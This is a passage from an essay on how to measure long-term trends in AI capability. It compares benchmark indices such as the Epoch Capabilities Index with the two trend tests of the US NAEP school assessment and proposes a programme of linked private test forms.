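The two indices can give very different impressions of how far open-weight models are behind the leader. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index replaced version 4.3, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, as Artificial Analysis reported at the launch. The gap grew because the new tests were harder for open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index instead. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index. Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model, had reached that level 64 days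 before Kimi's files became public on 4 November. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leader at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Globaia also needed a separate trend measure. It used the Intelligence Index for its chart until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models and so could no longer show progress since 2023.

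This division of labour resembles NAEP's, but the two indices are less independent than NAEP's two tests. The LTT has its own questions and its own sample of students, so a problem with main NAEP's questions does not affect it. The Progress Index is a second calculation from the firm's own evaluations, so if a benchmark leaks or its judge becomes more lenient, both indices can be wrong in the same direction.

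The Progress Index also depends on a supply of suitable tests. datamager, who rebuilt the Intelligence Index on an IRT scale, proposes three rules. At least three tests should be too hard for the best models, no test should account for more than 40% of the measurement, and evaluators should replace any test they expect to saturate within six months. When datamager wrote, only two tests were hard enough.

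### One number for many abilities

The most basic objection is that a single number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index launched, for example, six different models led its nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, though it was 12 points behind on the overall index.

Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in their method's prediction errors. It underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and overestimated several Claude models' scores on GeoBench, which involves images. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general capability, and the second, nicknamed "Claudiness", separated models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

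Hardy and colleagues' analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard supports both sides of this argument. They found a general ability that a single scale can measure, but they also found separate factors for each benchmark, so part of every score reflects something other than that ability.

The main danger for a trend line is that the mix of benchmarks changes. Suppose AI improves by 1 unit a year at coding and 0.2 at reading, and an index roughly averages the two. If half the benchmarks test coding, the index rises by 0.6 a year. If evaluators then add coding tests until they make up 80% of the benchmarks, it rises by 0.84 a year. Progress appears to have sped up by 40%, although neither ability is improving faster. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a shift of this kind could account for some of the acceleration they found in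 2024.

They defend the single number by arguing that it predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explained 81% of the variation on average. That is good enough to measure large changes over several years, but two models a few points apart may simply have different strengths.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to the same level as the general index, so a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Because of this scaling, the indices can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming.

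### The same ranking with different distances

An index can rank models correctly and still get the pace of progress wrong. For three models released a year apart, one analysis might give scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and another 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. The ranking is the same, but the first analysis shows steady progress and the second shows the annual gain quadrupling from 0.2 to 0.8.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into an IRT-style measure of model quality and used it to estimate how fast the price of a given quality of AI was falling. The estimate was 0.73 log points a year, so the price roughly halved each year. When Zhu left out the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the new ranking of models agreed almost perfectly with the old one, at 0.998, but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate.

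This weakens a common argument for trusting benchmark indices, which is that their rankings hardly change when evaluators remove a few tests. Ho and colleagues checked the trend as well as the ranking. They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and got a median gain of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. But contaminated benchmarks aren't a random selection, so Zhu's check is more demanding.

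Ho and colleagues also ran a closer equivalent, comparing benchmarks that leading developers had used to report their results with benchmarks that none of them had used. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or between two and three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could have missed a modest effect.

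The choice of curve also affects the distances. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data just as well. With a slope of 1, the S-curve rises by 25 percentage points per unit at its steepest. On a straight line with that gradient, an improvement from 96% to 98% is worth 0.08 units, compared with 0.7 on the S-curve. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That property depends partly on using the S-curve, which the data don't favor over the straight line.

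Raschka avoids much of this problem by reporting the lag in days. The lag depends only on which commercial model first matched the open-weight one, so it would change if the two models swapped places in the ranking, but not if parts of the scale were stretched or squeezed.

### Past scores that move

The ECI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so a new result can change the scores of models that nobody has re-tested. Epoch AI warns of this and says it may reconsider the two models that set the scale.

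Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so a new estimate of either model's ability can change other models' scores. Suppose that on the raw scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 0, GPT-5 at 1 and a newer model at 2.2. Converting the raw distances proportionally gives the newer model a score of 174. If later results raise GPT-5's raw estimate to 1.1 and leave the other two unchanged, GPT-5 still scores 150, but the newer model falls to 170.

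NAEP's links to its 1980s scale and datamager's frozen scores avoid this, but they also preserve early mistakes. Re-estimating everything can correct those mistakes with later evidence, so it is better when the first estimates are poor, as they often are for very hard new benchmarks.

The movement does little harm if readers can tell which edition of the index a score comes from. In his gallery of AI models, Raschka stores the date he collected each set of Intelligence Index scores, and his software doesn't update them if the index version doesn't match. An evaluator that re-estimates an index could likewise keep every dated edition, and should draw each trend line from a single edition.

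### Thin overlap

Testing all 179 models on all 38 benchmarks would have produced 6,802 scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of these (19%) and had to estimate 253 numbers from them. Coverage in the ECI is also thin. In ECI data collected by Vyas, each model has 4 to 21 benchmark results, with a median of 8.

When few models connect two tests, an error in one model's score can distort the estimates for other tests and models. In the earlier example, model Y scored 88% on test A. Suppose it had seen some of the questions in training and would otherwise have scored 80%. Its capability should then have been 1.4 instead of 2, B's difficulty 3.4 instead of 4, and Z's capability 3.4 instead of 4. An old model's contaminated score on an old test has made Z, a new model, look 0.6 units better, although Z never saw the leaked questions. If ten equally informative models had linked the two tests and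 only Y's score was inflated, the error would have been about 0.06 units.

The scores are also not missing at random, because developers choose which results to publish and evaluators tend to run expensive tests only on the best models. The ECI takes many of its older scores from developers' own reports. Epoch AI reduces the resulting bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones. It also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and commercial models look smaller than it is.

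Differences in testing conditions also add error. Many of the outside scores were produced with different harnesses, and when a model had several scores on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. Even a small change in marking can matter if it affects a linking test where scores are near the maximum. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the judge on three tests in August, most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, but one rose by 2.7 points.

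More testing would help more than better statistical methods. An evaluator could find pairs of benchmarks where few models have been tested on both, then run some stored models on each pair, choosing models likely to score between about 20% and 80% on both benchmarks.

### No stable content

Even with perfect overlap, a joint scale would have no fixed subject matter. The ECI's benchmarks range from WinoGrande, which tests common sense in short sentences, to FrontierCode, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's work. A strong model of 2026 would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, and GPT-4 would probably fail nearly everything on FrontierCode. A chain of other models and tests connects the two benchmarks' scores, and the meaning of "capability" can change gradually along it.

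The LTT changed more than officials claimed, but NAEP could still describe the reading skills that a score of 250 represented. Epoch AI provides a partial substitute by publishing a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI into an expected score, so a reader can see what a model with an ECI of 150 is likely to score on a particular test. However, the curves come from the same fit as the ECI and change when the fit changes.

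Another approach defines difficulty without using models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales, each for a different kind of demand that a task can make. A written rubric describes the levels of each scale, and people or an AI model can apply it to any question. A question's level stays the same as models improve, because it depends on what the question requires.

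These ratings could give evaluators a description of a benchmark's content detailed enough to guide new questions, which NAEP lacked when it replaced questions in the LTT. If the old questions had mostly required level 3 on one scale and level 4 on another, replacements could be written to require the same levels. Evaluators would also have 18 trends to follow instead of one, which answers part of the objection to a single number. But rating thousands of questions this way usually takes an AI model, and a new model might apply the same rubric more strictly. Evaluators would need to keep a set of questions rated by people and check each new AI rater against it.

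## What to conclude when two trend lines disagree

The average mathematics score of fourth-graders on main NAEP rose by 27 points between 1990 and 2009, while the average for 9-year-olds on the LTT rose by only 13 points between 1990 and 2008. About three in five of the LTT's 9-year-olds are fourth-graders, so both figures describe much the same generation of children.

Readers with only one of these tests would not have known how much the answer depended on the choice of test. In a 1963 passage that Haertel quotes, Cronbach, one of NAEP's planners, gave a related reason for measuring more than current teaching aims to achieve. A new mathematics course might drop nearly all computation, but people could still reasonably ask how well its students compute. Testing them would either reassure the doubters or show what the course had sacrificed.

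A gap between two trend lines can have several causes. The tests may cover different content, and students may have improved more at one kind than the other. The test-takers may differ too. If children start school later, for example, the average age rises in a test of fourth-graders but not in a test of 9-year-olds. A change in procedure can move one line, as in the reading anomaly of 1986. Teachers or AI developers may have prepared for one test in particular. Every score also contains some chance error, so two lines would rarely match exactly even if nothing else differed.

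NAEP discourages direct comparisons of scores between the two tests, but accepts that comparing their patterns over time may be informative if readers keep the differences in content in mind.

### Main NAEP and the LTT from 1990 to 2009

Beaton and Chromy (2010), in *NAEP Trends*, made the most thorough comparison of this kind. They first converted main NAEP's scores so that both tests had the same average and standard deviation in the first year they shared, which was 1990 for mathematics and 1992 for reading. They used the same formula that testers use to link equivalent groups. In eighth-grade mathematics, the standard deviation in 1990 was 36 points on main NAEP and 31 on the LTT, so main NAEP's 20-point rise by 2009 became a rise of about 18 points on the LTT's scale. An error in a starting average would move the whole line up or down but would not change its slope.

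NAEP often gave the two tests in different years, so Beaton and Chromy fitted a straight line to each series and compared the slopes. They also allowed each line to jump when NAEP began testing more students with disabilities and English learners, but none of the jumps was statistically significant. The table shows the estimated gain over ten years in LTT points. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published p-values.

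| | Main NAEP | LTT | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 / age 9 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 2 to 12 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 / age 13 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.5 | just above 0 to 5 |
| Mathematics, grade 12 / age 17 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −3 to 10 |
| Reading, grade 4 / age 9 | 4.8 | 6.8 | −2.0 | −7 to 3 |
| Reading, grade 8 / age 13 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 to 5 |
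| Reading, grade 12 / age 17 | −4.9 | −2.7 | −2.2 | −12 to 8 |

Two of the six differences are statistically significant, both in mathematics. If the tests had the same underlying trends and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26%, but the chance of two or more would be only 3%.

Later summaries of these results differ. Haertel wrote that virtually none of the differences were statistically significant, which understates the evidence for mathematics. According to the abstract on the American Institutes for Research's *NAEP Trends* page, the two tests produce "highly similar results". That is fair for the direction of the trends, since neither test showed a significant decline. But among the youngest students, mathematics scores rose almost twice as fast on main NAEP as on the LTT.

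Haertel was right that the comparison had little power to detect differences. Each assessment contributed a single average to the fitted line, or two in a year with a bridge study, no matter how many thousands of students took it. Each line therefore rested on only 6 to 11 averages, and main NAEP's old mathematics line for grade 12 stopped in 2000. Comparing two slopes also combines their errors. If each slope has a standard error of 2 points per decade, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8, so the two tests have to disagree by more than 5 points per decade before the difference is statistically significant. The reading results for the oldest students don't show that the tests agree, because they are compatible with trends that differ by 10 points per decade as well as with identical trends.

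### Why the mathematics lines separated

To check whether the difference between age and grade samples could explain the gap, Beaton and Chromy repeated the analysis with only 9-year-olds in fourth grade and 13-year-olds in eighth grade. The gap in mathematics stayed almost the same for the younger students, at 7.2 points per decade instead of 7.0. For the older students it grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points but was no longer statistically significant, because the smaller samples gave less precise results. Readers could mistake this loss of significance for evidence that sampling had caused the gap.

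Beaton and Chromy also checked the effect of changes in the population. Between 1990 and 2009, the share of white students among main NAEP's fourth-graders fell from 75% to 56%, and the share of Hispanic students rose from 6% to 21%. White, Black and Hispanic students, and all others taken together, each gained at least 27.2 points in mathematics, yet the overall average rose by only 26.6 because the groups with lower averages had become a larger part of the total. Beaton and Chromy recalculated the averages as if each group had kept its original share. This made the trends on both tests more positive but left a gap of 7.4 points per decade between them for the youngest students.

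These checks leave differences in content as a likely explanation, although Beaton and Chromy did not examine them. According to Haertel, half the LTT's mathematics questions for 9- and 13-year-olds are about numbers and calculation, a larger share than on main NAEP, especially at age 13. If schools in the 1990s and 2000s taught more of what main NAEP covered, students would have improved faster on main NAEP than on the LTT without anyone drilling them for the test. Both trend lines would then correctly describe progress in different skills.

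In an earlier comparison, which Kolen summarizes, Barron and Koretz (1996) also thought the LTT's trends would probably have been somewhat different if its content had been closer to main NAEP's. They thought a similar mix of question types might have changed the trends too. They found signs that sampling by age affected both the overall trend and the trends for particular groups. Beaton and Chromy's results partly support the point about age. Restricting the LTT's 13-year-olds to eighth-graders turned a reading gain of 0.5 points per decade into a loss of 4.2. But the same restriction turned main NAEP's gain of 2 points into a loss of 0.1, so much of the effect was common to both tests.

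Barron and Koretz also found that the two assessments recorded race and ethnicity differently. Main NAEP gave priority to students' own answers, while the LTT used the judgement of the person giving the test. This had a large effect on which students NAEP counted as Hispanic, so the two trend lines for Hispanic students could differ even if every student would have scored equally well on both tests.

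### Boys and girls on the two science tests

Two tests can also show different gaps between the same two groups in a single year. Kolen compared boys' and girls' scores on the 1996 science tests. Because the tests used different scales, he divided each gap by half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all students' scores. The table shows how far the median boy scored above the median girl on this measure.

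| | Main NAEP | LTT |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 / age 9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Grade 8 / age 13 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Grade 12 / age 17 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The gap in boys' favour was larger on the LTT at every grade and at all five percentiles Kolen examined. These 15 comparisons are weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because the five at each grade come from the same students.

Kolen suggested that the LTT's greater use of multiple-choice questions might be partly responsible, but he could not establish the cause. The LTT's old science content is another possible cause. NAEP could have separated the two by giving random groups of students the same science content in both formats. If the boys' lead had been larger only on the multiple-choice version, format would have been the cause.

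The two tests gave different results for how far girls were behind in science. Even the relative comparisons that Goldstein preferred can therefore depend on the choice of test.

### Whether two trend lines confuse the public

*Streamlining the Design of NAEP* (1999), by a committee of the National Research Council, argued that NAEP should combine its separate tests, partly because conflicting results could confuse people. Between 1988 and 1990, for example, fourth-grade reading scores rose on main NAEP while the LTT's scores for 9-year-olds fell. The committee compared the tests over 12 combinations of subject, grade and period, and found dissimilar results in eight. It accepted that a second test can expose problems of method, but did not think it was obvious what to conclude when the results conflicted.

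Many of these conflicts may have been due to chance, because the periods were only two to four years long. Between 1992 and 1994, main NAEP's fourth-grade reading average fell by about 3 points on the LTT's scale, while the LTT's own average did not change. If the sampling errors in 1994 were similar to those in 1992, the difference between the two changes had a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 3-point gap was not statistically significant.

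Haertel considers the confusion argument weak. He cites Stedman's reply that conflicting results are just as much a reason to keep both tests and investigate why the results differ. In Haertel's view, "no one is well served by hiding evidence" that reading tests, or mathematics tests, do not all measure the same thing.

Beaton and Chromy were more willing to give up the separate trend test. Because the lines were so similar, they asked why NAEP needed both. They suggested adding an age-based sample to main NAEP, converting the LTT's results to main NAEP's scale and perhaps dropping the separate LTT samples. They thought the conversion would be imprecise but adequate for most purposes.

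The mathematics results are a strong argument against replacing the long-term trend assessment (LTT) with main NAEP. When scores are converted so that the fourth-grade main NAEP average equals the age-9 LTT average in 1990, the two are about 14 points apart by 2008. If NAEP had dropped the LTT in 1990 and used main NAEP to continue its trend line, the apparent gain would have roughly doubled. The public would have had one clear answer, but it would have been wrong about the skills the LTT measured.

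The committee's concern about confusion is still reasonable. NAEP publishes the two trends separately, so readers have to find and explain any conflict themselves. It could instead publish both gains together, with the uncertainty of the difference between them and a short description of what each test covers.

### Whether AI progress has accelerated

AI researchers have used several trend lines to check a single claim. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

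- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML V2

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Another option used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest results, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process.

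The analysts prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can affect the trend. One version used only models that had set a new record, and another used the main releases of three leading companies. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

Progress had accelerated on three of the measures. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data could not determine the exact rate of growth.

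On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on work under such limits. The other is that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. Beaton and Chromy's analysis could also easily have missed one for the oldest students.

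The agreement among the other three is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI now draws partly on METR's time horizons and all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated similarly. The evidence supports an acceleration in programming and mathematics, but it is much weaker for AI capabilities in general.

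New tests could help explain the WeirdML result. Evaluators could lengthen the early part of the trend by running more of the older models that are still available. They could also give old and new models more attempts and some tools. If reasoning models then pulled ahead, the original limits probably hid the acceleration. If not, the faster progress on the other measures would look more specific to the skills those measures cover.

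### A fixed private test and a refreshed public one

Suppose an evaluator keeps one private test unchanged and regularly adds new questions to a public one. After a year, the best model has gained 1.0 units of ability on the private test and 1.6 on the public test. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could other causes, and the evaluator can check each of them.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
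|---|---|---|
| Chance | Add tasks and repeat the runs | The interval for the gap still includes zero |
| A faulty link between versions of the public test | Run stored older models on the newest version | The same models appear stronger on the new version |
| Different harnesses | Run both tests in the same harness | The gap shrinks |
| Saturation of the private test | Add harder private questions of the same kind | The newer model gains more than before |
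| Familiarity with the public questions | Write unpublished questions of the same kind | The gap shrinks on the unpublished questions |
| Different content | Compare only tasks that require similar skills | The gap shrinks on those tasks |

The evaluator should first check whether chance could explain the gap, because this check may make the others unnecessary. If each gain has a standard error of 0.2 units, the gap of 0.6 units has a standard error of 0.28 and is barely statistically significant.

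If the gap remains, the unpublished questions can show how much of it comes from familiarity. If the model's gain on them, adjusted for their difficulty, is 1.1 units, familiarity explains about 0.5 units of the 0.6-unit gap. If the gain is still 1.6 units, the cause is more likely to be different content or training aimed at the public test's format. Testing the model on similar tasks in another format would help to distinguish between these two causes.

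If the private test shows the larger gain, its questions may have leaked through repeated testing, or the new public questions may be harder than the evaluator estimated. Harder questions would make progress on the public test look slower than it is.

Errors can also cancel out. If contamination adds 0.5 units to the public gain and a faulty link removes 0.5, the public line will match an accurate private line even though it contains two large errors. An evaluator who investigates only when the lines disagree would miss both, so some of these checks are worth running on a regular schedule.

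## A two-test programme for AI capabilities

Running such checks year after year requires a private test that hardly changes, a public test that is updated, and an organisation that can pay for both. Researchers have proposed most of these parts, but there seems to be no published plan for a complete AI programme modelled on NAEP. The programme below combines their proposals with lessons from NAEP's history.

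### Proposals that come close

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also runs the PISA school tests, has already used a fixed test to track AI. According to its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, it asked experts in 2016 and again in 2021–22 how well AI could do on the literacy and numeracy tests of its Survey of Adult Skills. The results depended on the experts' judgement, so a different group of experts could have produced a different trend.

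The OECD has since tried a fixed scale that describes nine human abilities, such as language and social interaction, at five levels each. It plans to update its ratings of AI on this scale as new results appear. Human abilities change little over time, so the OECD expects the scale to stay informative until AI surpasses them. But five broad levels are too coarse to show a year's progress, and the scale stops at human performance.

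Other proposals keep some of the items from one version to the next. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests that successive versions of a leaderboard should share tasks whose difficulty analysts hold constant. The idea is sound, but the paper's example is odd because it proposes linking two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard through BIG-Bench, which is not among the six benchmarks it lists for the first version.

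Habba, Itzhak and colleagues developed this approach furthest in *Growing Pains*. They fit an IRT model to a first benchmark and choose up to a few hundred of its questions as anchors. When a new benchmark arrives, they estimate its difficulty while keeping the existing anchors' estimates fixed, then choose more anchors from it. A new model answers only the anchors, and the method predicts its score on everything else. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the actual scores on average.

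The method has been tested less thoroughly than these figures suggest, because Habba and colleagues added the benchmarks in random order. Their experiment did not show whether the scale holds when each new benchmark is much harder than the last. Choosing 100 questions at random also ranked the models almost as well, with a correlation to the full results of 0.91 instead of 0.94.

Two further projects resemble a main test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam in which developers commit to a model in advance, all models use one harness, and the organisers must release the material afterwards. *Position* (2026) describes how LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month. If the oldest questions go first, results a month apart share five-sixths of their questions, and the overlap falls to zero by six months.

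### Three ways to keep the trend

An evaluator could keep one test permanently, run a series of fixed tests that overlap in time, or use a statistical scale to link a private core of tasks to an updated main test.

| | Permanent test | Overlapping chain | Private core on a joint scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Limited to the original tasks | Grows with each new test | Widest |
| Secrecy | Weakens every year | Strongest | Weak for the core, weaker for public tasks |
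| Cost | Lowest | High | High, unless others already run the main test |
| Linking | None needed | Strong between neighbouring tests | Depends on the statistical model and the overlap |

A permanent test gives the most trustworthy trend while it works, but the useful-life formula suggests it may work for only a few years. It also requires sharing the same tasks widely. If ten companies each release four models a year, the evaluator sends them the tasks 400 times in a decade.

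In an overlapping chain, each form (a set of tasks written to the same plan) might serve for eighteen months, so the same companies would receive its tasks about 60 times. The evaluator also has to keep writing new tasks and test many models twice. Linking errors add up, but they matter less than in NAEP because AI changes much faster. Suppose the best models gain 1.5 units a year on the IRT scale and each link has a standard error of 0.08 units. Six links then have a combined standard error of about 0.2 units, or seven weeks of progress. Errors that all run in the same direction would do more harm. If each of the six links overstated ability by 0.1 units, the total error would equal about five months of progress.

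Zhu's measure of model quality already relies on something like an unplanned chain of benchmarks. Among its anchor benchmarks, HellaSwag saturated in 2023, MATH Level 5 in 2025 and a set of mock competition problems in 2026, while others had not yet saturated.

A joint scale can include almost any benchmark, but it needs many models that have taken both the old and new tests. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 reference models and reliable ones only with about 100. Any contamination in the main test would also affect the trend.

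The overlapping chain is the most defensible way to measure the trend. It resembles the design with small updates that Kolen considered for NAEP, but uses stored models instead of random groups of students. A joint scale is still useful for checking the chain.

### Specifying the chain

The programme starts with a written framework. In draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST asks evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. *Improving LLM Leaderboards* criticises benchmark papers for often spending only a couple of sentences on this. The framework should name the abilities, the kinds of task that require them, the tools a model may use and what the test leaves out. It is detailed enough if two teams, working separately, can use it to write test forms that are about equally difficult for the same stored models.

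Each form could have 200 private tasks in five bands of difficulty, from tasks that models from three years ago usually solved to tasks that no current model can do. Habba and colleagues found that covering the whole range gave much better predictions than choosing only the tasks that separate current models most sharply. The programme keeps another 40 tasks in reserve.

For every result, the programme records the exact model, harness, tools, token budget, number of attempts and any AI judge, and it stores the full answers. Where possible, it should use tasks that software can mark. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same research proposals. Two of the three new judges were more lenient on average, although planners often assume that new judges are stricter. One of those two gave 93% of the proposals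 the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked set changed. Correcting the average barely reduced disagreements over individual proposals. A new judge should therefore re-mark stored answers before its marks count towards any result. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 judgements.

The programme also needs a set of preserved reference models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, calls for planned panels of shared models or items whenever a benchmark changes, and for an open-weight "sentinel panel" that evaluators test repeatedly. Across the seven models that link METR's two versions, he found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a 10% gain in the logarithm of the old time horizon would appear as a gain of about 12% in the new one. With seven models, evaluators could reliably detect only a slope that differs from 1 by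 about 25% or more. Costa estimates that they would need 23 to 31 models to detect a 10% difference.

Fewer models are needed if their abilities are more widely spread, because the precision of a slope depends on that spread. Doubling it would cut the 31 models to about 10. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, uses 20 reference models chosen from nearly 200 so that their win rates are about 5 points apart, from 2% to 96%. For a general trend test, 24 models from several companies would be a reasonable start, with a few added each year.

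Writers must begin the next form long before the current one saturates. Both forms should run together while the best score is no higher than about 80%, because links through scores near the maximum are imprecise. The score p at which writing should start is given by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.39 − r × L

where 1.39 is the value of the left side at 80%, r is the best models' yearly gain in units on the form, and L is the number of years it takes to write and check a new one. If r is 1.5 and L is one year, writing should start when the best score reaches 47%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, where r was about 5.7, it should have started at 1%. Tier 4's best score at launch was already 5%, so its successor would have been late from the first day.

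During a bridge run, the reference models and the best current models take both forms in the same harness within a few weeks. The new form also keeps 40 tasks from the old one, which provides a second link. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method for using such shared items that gives more weight to items with more responses, leaves out those whose estimates are not yet stable, and carries the uncertainty of the link into the final results.

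To check for drift, the programme compares new models' scores on the regular tasks with their scores on the reserve. It also looks for tasks that are unusually easy for one company's models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) offers a way to keep this check fair by selecting stable items using answers from half of the companies, then scoring the other half's models on them, so that no company's answers help choose the items used to test its own models.

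The programme should publish retired tasks so that outsiders can check them for mistakes, but it should wait to publish Form A until Form C has replaced Form B. Once tasks are public, new models may have trained on them, and the programme can't use those models to redo a doubtful link between forms.

Finally, the programme needs rules for reporting breaks, written before anyone sees the results. *JP-TL-Bench* marks breaks with version numbers. A change from 1.0 to 1.0.1 means scores remain comparable, a change to 1.1 means they are roughly comparable, and a change to 2.0 means they are not. A trend test could add a numerical rule. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats a benchmark as a new version if more than half of the models scored both times have changed scores and the median change is at least one point. This rule can detect unannounced changes.

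### Two revisions with invented numbers

In this invented example, a score of 50% on Form A equals 500 points on the trend scale, and each unit of ability equals 100 points. In January 2027 the best model scores 30%, which equals 415 points. Six months later the best score passes 47%, so writers begin Form B.

In July 2028, a new model scores 80% on Form A and 78% on the reserve tasks, so there is no sign of a leak. The 24 reference models take both forms.

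| Reference models | Form A | Form B | Difference in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weakest | 25% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Eight in the middle | 50% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Eight strongest | 75% | 38% | 1.6 |

Form B is about 1.6 units harder than Form A at every level, and the 40 shared tasks give nearly the same estimate. The programme adds 160 points to Form B results to continue the trend line. The best model's 45% on Form B converts to 640 points, compared with 639 from Form A. Since 45% is already close to the trigger, writers have to start on Form C almost immediately.

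By July 2029, the best model scores 80% on Form B, or 799 points. The gain since January 2027 is 384 points. If the standard error is 8 points for the link and 15 points for each of the two scores, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 340 to 428 points.

Form C includes tasks that take many more steps with software tools, because the people who wrote the framework thought the old tasks had become unrealistically short. This time the reference models' results differ. Among models that score 60% on Form B, those trained for long tasks score 35% on Form C and the others score 20%. Form C is therefore 1.0 units harder than Form B for the models trained for long tasks and 1.8 units harder for the others.

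In April 2030, a new model scores 75% on Form C. That converts to about 870 points using the first group's conversion and 950 using the second's. The best models have been gaining about 150 points a year, so the 80-point difference equals about half a year of progress. The programme's rules forbid a conversion that depends so much on the type of model, so the programme starts a new line.

| Date | Best model's score | First line | Second line |
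|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 30% on Form A | 415 | – |
| July 2028 | 80% on Form A, 45% on Form B | 639 | – |
| July 2029 | 80% on Form B, 50% on Form C | 799 | 500 |
| April 2030 | 75% on Form C | – | 610 |

Readers can see a gain of 384 points before the break and 110 after it. Adding the two gains would mix progress in two somewhat different abilities. The programme could also have written a Form C with tasks like the old ones and moved the longer tasks to the main test. That would usually be the better decision, and the programme has a chance to make it before publishing anything because the reference models disagree.

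### How NAEP's trend test lost its place in the queue

A 2002 federal law requires the US government to continue the long-term trend test in reading and mathematics at ages 9, 13 and 17. It also requires main NAEP in those subjects at least every two years in grades 4 and 8, but sets no interval for the trend test, a difference that mattered when money was short.

The LTT normally takes place every four years, according to Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs*. After the 2012 test, NAEP postponed the next one from 2016 to 2020 and then to 2024, which Haertel attributes mainly to its budget. Bellwether's *NAEP Results Again Show That Biennial National Tests Aren't Worth It* points out that the budget later recovered and grew, but the governing board spent the extra money on other priorities, mainly the move to digital tests. NAEP eventually gave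 the LTT in 2020, after an eight-year gap.

Anderson's *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* reports that in 2025 the Education Department did not fund the test for 17-year-olds, although the law names that age. NAEP has published no trend results for 17-year-olds since 2012. After cuts to the department, the next LTT results for any age are not due until 2033.

A legal duty to run a trend test therefore does little to protect it without a timetable and dedicated funding. The test is easy to postpone because skipping one year seems to do little harm, and mostly to people who will want the data later. An AI programme should commit the money for each form's successor when the form is first used, and start work on the successor when results reach the trigger score rather than on a fixed date.

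If the money runs out, the programme should prioritise preserving models and their results over running new tests. It can then fill in a missed year later by testing the preserved models. NAEP cannot do this for the 17-year-olds it did not test in 2025.

### Who could hold the tasks, the money and the models

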